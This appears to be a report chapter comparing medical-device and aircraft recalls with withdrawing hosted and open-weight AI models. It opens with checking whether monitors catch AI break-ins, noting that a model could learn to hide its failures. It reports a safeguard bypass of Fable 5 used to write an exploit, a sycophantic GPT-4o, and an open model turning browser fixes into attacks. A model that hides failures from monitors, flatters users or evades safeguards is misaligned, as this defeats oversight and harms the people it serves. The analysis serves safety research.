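By this estimate, Anthropic has found all the serious break-ins. But the searches were not independent. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the larger search, and Claude helped review the records. Both searches would have missed an incident that left no sign of internet access in the logs, or one that Claude consistently misread. The numbers are also far too small for a precise estimate.

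A better check would be to plant failures and see how many the monitors find. If they found 45 of 50 planted failures and also nine real ones, a developer could estimate that there were about ten real ones in total. This estimate would hold only if the real failures were about as easy to find as the planted ones. If a model had learned to hide its failures, they would be harder to find, and the developer would underestimate how many the monitors had missed. OpenAI plans a related check, using automated tests to regularly probe whether its security controls work.

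## Whether the remedy reaches every copy in use

An AI provider can withdraw a model from its own servers within a day, but nobody can take back copies that people have downloaded. Medical devices fall between these two cases. A manufacturer usually knows which hospitals bought a device but often not which patients have it, and removing an implant can be more dangerous than leaving it in.

### How a device recall works

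In the United States, the manufacturer nearly always starts a recall itself. The FDA can require one if a company refuses to act on a device that could kill or seriously injure people, but according to the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*, it has rarely needed to. Before requiring a recall, the agency orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The company can ask for a hearing, and the FDA can later extend the order to a recall.

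A recall often leaves the product where it is. A device recall can be a removal, which takes the device away from where it is used, or a correction, which deals with the problem on the spot. A correction might involve repairing the device, changing its settings or monitoring the patients who have it. For software, including the software in AI-enabled devices, it may be an update.

The FDA puts each recall into one of three classes:

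- Class I: The device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.
- Class II: The device may cause temporary or reversible harm, or has a remote chance of causing serious harm.
- Class III: The device is unlikely to cause any harm.

For Class I and II problems, the company must report to the FDA within ten working days of starting the correction or removal. For Class III, it only has to keep a record. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Recalls* database, the agency might not classify a recall until after the company has contacted its customers. The date in the public record can therefore be later than the date the recall began.

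Companies carried out roughly 1,000 device recalls a year in the United States in 2023 and 2024. The total is a poor measure of danger, because a recall may concern a misprinted label on a few boxes or a deadly fault in millions of machines. Figures from other countries are hard to compare. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* (Mishali, Sheffer and Negev, 2026) counts manufacturers' safety notices, which warn users of a risk and tell them what to do. These notices have made up 21% to 33% of the health ministry's device reports each year since 2019, and the ministry received 874 device reports in 2024.

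Under a 2013 rule, the FDA has phased in unique device identifiers, codes on the label or the device itself that help companies and hospitals trace affected devices. One part of the code identifies the model, and another can give the batch, serial number or expiry date. If a hospital scans the code into the patient's record during surgery, it can later find everyone who received a device from a faulty batch. Otherwise, staff may have to search old operating notes. A company that cannot tell which units are faulty may have to recall the whole product line.

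The company then checks whether its customers have acted. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* sets out five levels of checking, from contacting every customer to contacting none. Suppose a company sold a device to 500 hospitals, contacts 10% of them, and finds that all 50 have dealt with the problem. By the rule of three, up to about 6% of hospitals, or nearly 30, could still be using the faulty device.

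The FDA closes a recall when the company has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the product and it is reasonable to assume that this has been done. A recall can therefore close while some faulty devices remain in use.

### Breathing machines with crumbling foam

On 14 June 2021, the Dutch company Philips recalled several models of ventilators and of machines that help people with sleep apnoea breathe at night, more than five million devices in total. Foam fitted to reduce noise could break down, and users could inhale the particles or gases it gave off.

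FDA inspectors later found emails showing that Philips had discussed the problem with its foam supplier in October 2015, more than five and a half years before the recall. ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* found that the company had received over 3,700 complaints in 11 years without passing them on to the FDA. Between 2011 and April 2021, Philips sent the agency only 30 reports that it linked to the foam. By the end of September 2023, the FDA had received over 116,000 additional reports, including 561 that mentioned a death. Publicity prompted many of these, and they do not show that the foam killed anyone, but they do show how few of the problems had reached the FDA before the recall.

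The recall began before Philips had enough replacements. People with sleep apnoea had to choose between using a machine that might be harmful and going without treatment, while some people on ventilators could not stop using them. Many patients had bought their machines from local suppliers, so Philips didn't know who they were and asked them to register. In March 2022, nine months into the recall, the FDA ordered the company to notify patients again because many still seemed unaware of it.

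At the end of 2022, Philips said it had produced about 90% of the replacement machines and repair kits. But the following spring, the FDA pointed out that considerably fewer had reached patients. Philips also had to recall some of the ventilators it had repaired, because the new foam could come loose and block the airflow.

The FDA acknowledges that telling patients about recalls is difficult, because they need to know whether a recall affects them and what to do about it. Better messages would have helped Philips' customers, but replacement machines would have helped them more.

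### The hip that a registry caught

The DePuy ASR, an artificial hip made by a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, had a metal ball that moved in a metal socket. As the surfaces wore, they shed metal particles that could damage the surrounding tissue, and surgeons then had to replace the joint.

Australia's national joint registry detected the problem early because it records both first hip replacements and repeat operations. Its staff can therefore calculate how often each model fails, even if no surgeon suspects the implant. The registry reported in 2007 that patients with one version of DePuy's ASR hip were having more repeat operations than expected. DePuy stopped selling the hip in Australia in December 2009, citing commercial reasons. It recalled the ASR worldwide on 24 August 2010, after British registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

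By then, about 93,000 people had received an ASR. The registry had produced a clear signal about three years before the worldwide recall, but surgeons in other countries kept implanting the hip in the meantime. The United States had no comparable national registry at the time.

The recall stopped new operations, but patients who had already had one needed scans and blood tests for metal, and many needed a second operation.

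### Heart leads that were safer left in

A defibrillator implanted in the chest can stop a dangerous heart rhythm with an electric shock. It needs a wire, called a lead, that runs through a vein into the heart. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead was unusually thin and tended to break. A broken lead could give a patient repeated, painful shocks for no reason, or fail to deliver one the patient needed to survive.

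Medtronic stopped selling the lead in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 worldwide. It did not advise removing them all. Scar tissue attaches a lead to the vein and the heart, so pulling it out can tear either. In 2009, Medtronic said at least 13 deaths might be linked to the leads, including four after attempts to remove a lead.

Suppose 10% of the leads eventually break, one break in 50 is fatal, and one removal in 200 is fatal. Leaving a working lead in place then carries a 0.2% risk of death and removing it carries a 0.5% risk, so removing every working lead would kill more than twice as many people as leaving them all in place. For a patient whose lead has already broken, removal would be safer, with a 0.5% risk of death instead of 2%.

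In 2008, Medtronic released software that reduced the danger without surgery. Doctors could load it onto the defibrillator from outside the body. It checked for electrical signs that the lead was failing and sounded an alarm, which often gave the patient time to reach a hospital. The software couldn't prevent the lead from breaking, and some leads failed with too little warning.

### The Airbus software correction

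Software can make the remedy much faster. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down while cruising in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 October | The aircraft pitches down |
| 7 November | The NTSB says this probably happened as control switched between two flight computers |
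| 28 November | Airbus tells airlines to act, and European and American regulators make it compulsory the same day |
| 1 December | Fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft still need work |

Airbus took 29 days to issue the alert, but airlines then needed only about three days to do most of the work. JetBlue had first treated the incident as a fault in one aircraft. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's fault report, in which mechanics blamed a flight computer, replaced it and cleared the aircraft to fly. Replacing the computer would not have fixed other aircraft with the same software.

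The aircraft had landed safely, with its recorders and flight computers intact. Investigators examined them, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial archive of accident records. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in computers running a recent version of the software. In the worst case, the tail surfaces that control the aircraft's pitch could move on their own and overload its structure.

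Airlines also had a remedy available, because they could go back to the previous version of the software and Airbus did not have to write and test a new one. A mechanic uploaded the old version in the cockpit from a portable device, which Airbus initially expected to take three hours per aircraft. The FAA estimated the labour cost at $255. Its directive also banned airlines from reinstalling the affected software, a precaution that Boeing had not taken with the MD-11 bearings.

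Even so, Airbus did not know exactly which aircraft needed the work. Reuters' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus* (2025) reports that the company lacked up-to-date information on which version each aircraft was using, and that its first alert did not list serial numbers. Airlines took about a day to identify the affected aircraft, and many found fewer than they had feared. In the United States, the FAA's directive applied to 2,007 aircraft, but only about 550 were thought likely to need the correction.

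Hardware again slowed the recall. At least one large airline did not have enough of the portable devices. Some older aircraft needed a new computer, although Oman Observer's *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025) reports that the number was lower than the 1,000 first estimated.

The NTSB's investigation was still open, and Reuters described the link between the software and the incident as possible but unproven. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's manufacturer, Thales, dispute the solar radiation explanation and allege that JetBlue knew about a recurring fault. If they are right about the cause, the older software may not have removed all of the danger. But the repair was cheap, and waiting for certainty would have left thousands of aircraft flying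 with a known weakness.

According to EASA, the European aviation regulator, a software update had introduced the weakness. Updates can spread mistakes as quickly as corrections, so people who run complicated systems have good reason to be wary of them. Ostrower (2026) reports in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* that bugs had led American airlines to avoid updating the flight management software on that aircraft. Unless a regulator makes an update compulsory, a manufacturer can finish a correction long before its customers install it.

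### Withdrawing a hosted AI model

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can apply a remedy without waiting for customers to install anything. Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed.

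Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that both were off. No device recall has reached all its users that fast. But the shutdown also cut off many people the order did not cover, much as a manufacturer that can't identify its faulty units has to recall the whole line.

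The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify weaknesses in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

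Anthropic has a commercial interest in that argument, but its tests partly support it. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, including several of its own older models and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Switching off Fable 5 therefore did little to keep this particular ability from attackers. The order may still have been reasonable given what officials knew on 12 June, since a single bypass can be the first sign of a more serious one.

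On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new safeguard blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The government used export controls, which restrict who may have access to a technology, and had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* analysed it. The FDA's recall process has published risk classes, a hearing for the company and a test for when a recall can end. The AI model could be shut off faster than a product could be recalled, but officials had no comparable process for deciding when to shut it off or turn it back on.

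### When users want the old model back

Users may not want a model withdrawn. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models people could choose in ChatGPT. Some users had come to depend on GPT-4o for company or emotional support, and many found its replacement cold. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers.

This was a product change, not a safety recall, but OpenAI had already rolled back GPT-4o in April because it flattered people, and critics thought it was still too eager to agree afterwards. The people most attached to such a model may be the ones it harms most, so a provider cannot treat their protests as proof that it is safe. The protests still matter, because someone who relies on a chatbot for support may be worse off if it disappears overnight, as a patient can be if a surgeon removes a working lead.

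OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not bring it back. The six-month delay shows that commercial pressure can undo a technically easy withdrawal, though OpenAI might not have restored the model in August if it had removed it because of a known danger.

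### Copies that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and ask websites to stop offering the old one, but it cannot delete copies from other people's computers. The developer does not know how many copies exist, because people can pass them on. It has no list of users to contact and no way to check whether they have stopped using the old version.

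A withdrawal could still reach many users. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so people often use them through cloud companies, which could stop running a dangerous version. This would protect users who don't know about the fault, but it would not stop criminal groups or governments with their own machines, who may want the dangerous version most.

Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match scores that closed models reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

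Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months over the period from January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, or chosen methods that do well on them, so the private tests are probably a better guide to real ability. None of these figures measures how long one particular dangerous skill takes to spread, which could be more or less than the average.

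Even by the longest estimate, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model may be available in an openly downloadable model within a year. Drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn stayed on sale for a median of ten years.

Since no remedy can reach the copies after release, developers have to apply it beforehand. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. This is better than relying on refusals, which fine-tuning can remove. But fine-tuning may also restore the skill, and Moonshot could only reduce the skills it had thought to measure.

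### Defending against the copies that remain

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the best reply to this problem in their case for resilience. They argue that people don't have to recall a dangerous model if they can protect whatever it would attack. An old copy does not improve unless someone works on it, while defenders can use newer, stronger models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Medtronic did something similar when it added an alarm to defibrillators whose leads it could not safely replace.

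How well this works depends on how quickly defences spread. Suppose a closed model reveals a weakness in many computers, and an open-weight model that can exploit it appears three months later. If the number of unprotected computers halves every month, only one in eight will still be vulnerable by then. If it halves every year, as it might for hospital machines or factory equipment that people rarely update, about 84% will be:

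Halving every month: 0.5^3 = 12.5%

Halving every year: 0.5^(3/12) ≈ 84%

The gap between closed and open-weight models is therefore useful only if defenders hear about the danger early and act on it. Attackers can also learn from the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, worked backwards from security fixes that were public in the Firefox browser's source code but had not yet gone out to users. The model produced working attacks for six releases of the browser, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim.

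Firefox can update itself on most users' computers soon after a new version comes out, so its makers could narrow this gap by publishing the fix and the update closer together. The gap is much longer for software that depends on a hospital or a small business to install each update. AI that finds weaknesses for defenders can also make every delay in installing a fix more dangerous.

Resilience works well against attacks on software that people can repair quickly. It works less well against biological weapons, because a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and given to millions of people. It offers little protection when a model harms the person using it. Someone who misses a flattering chatbot can run a similar open-weight model at home, and updating other people's computers won't change its replies.
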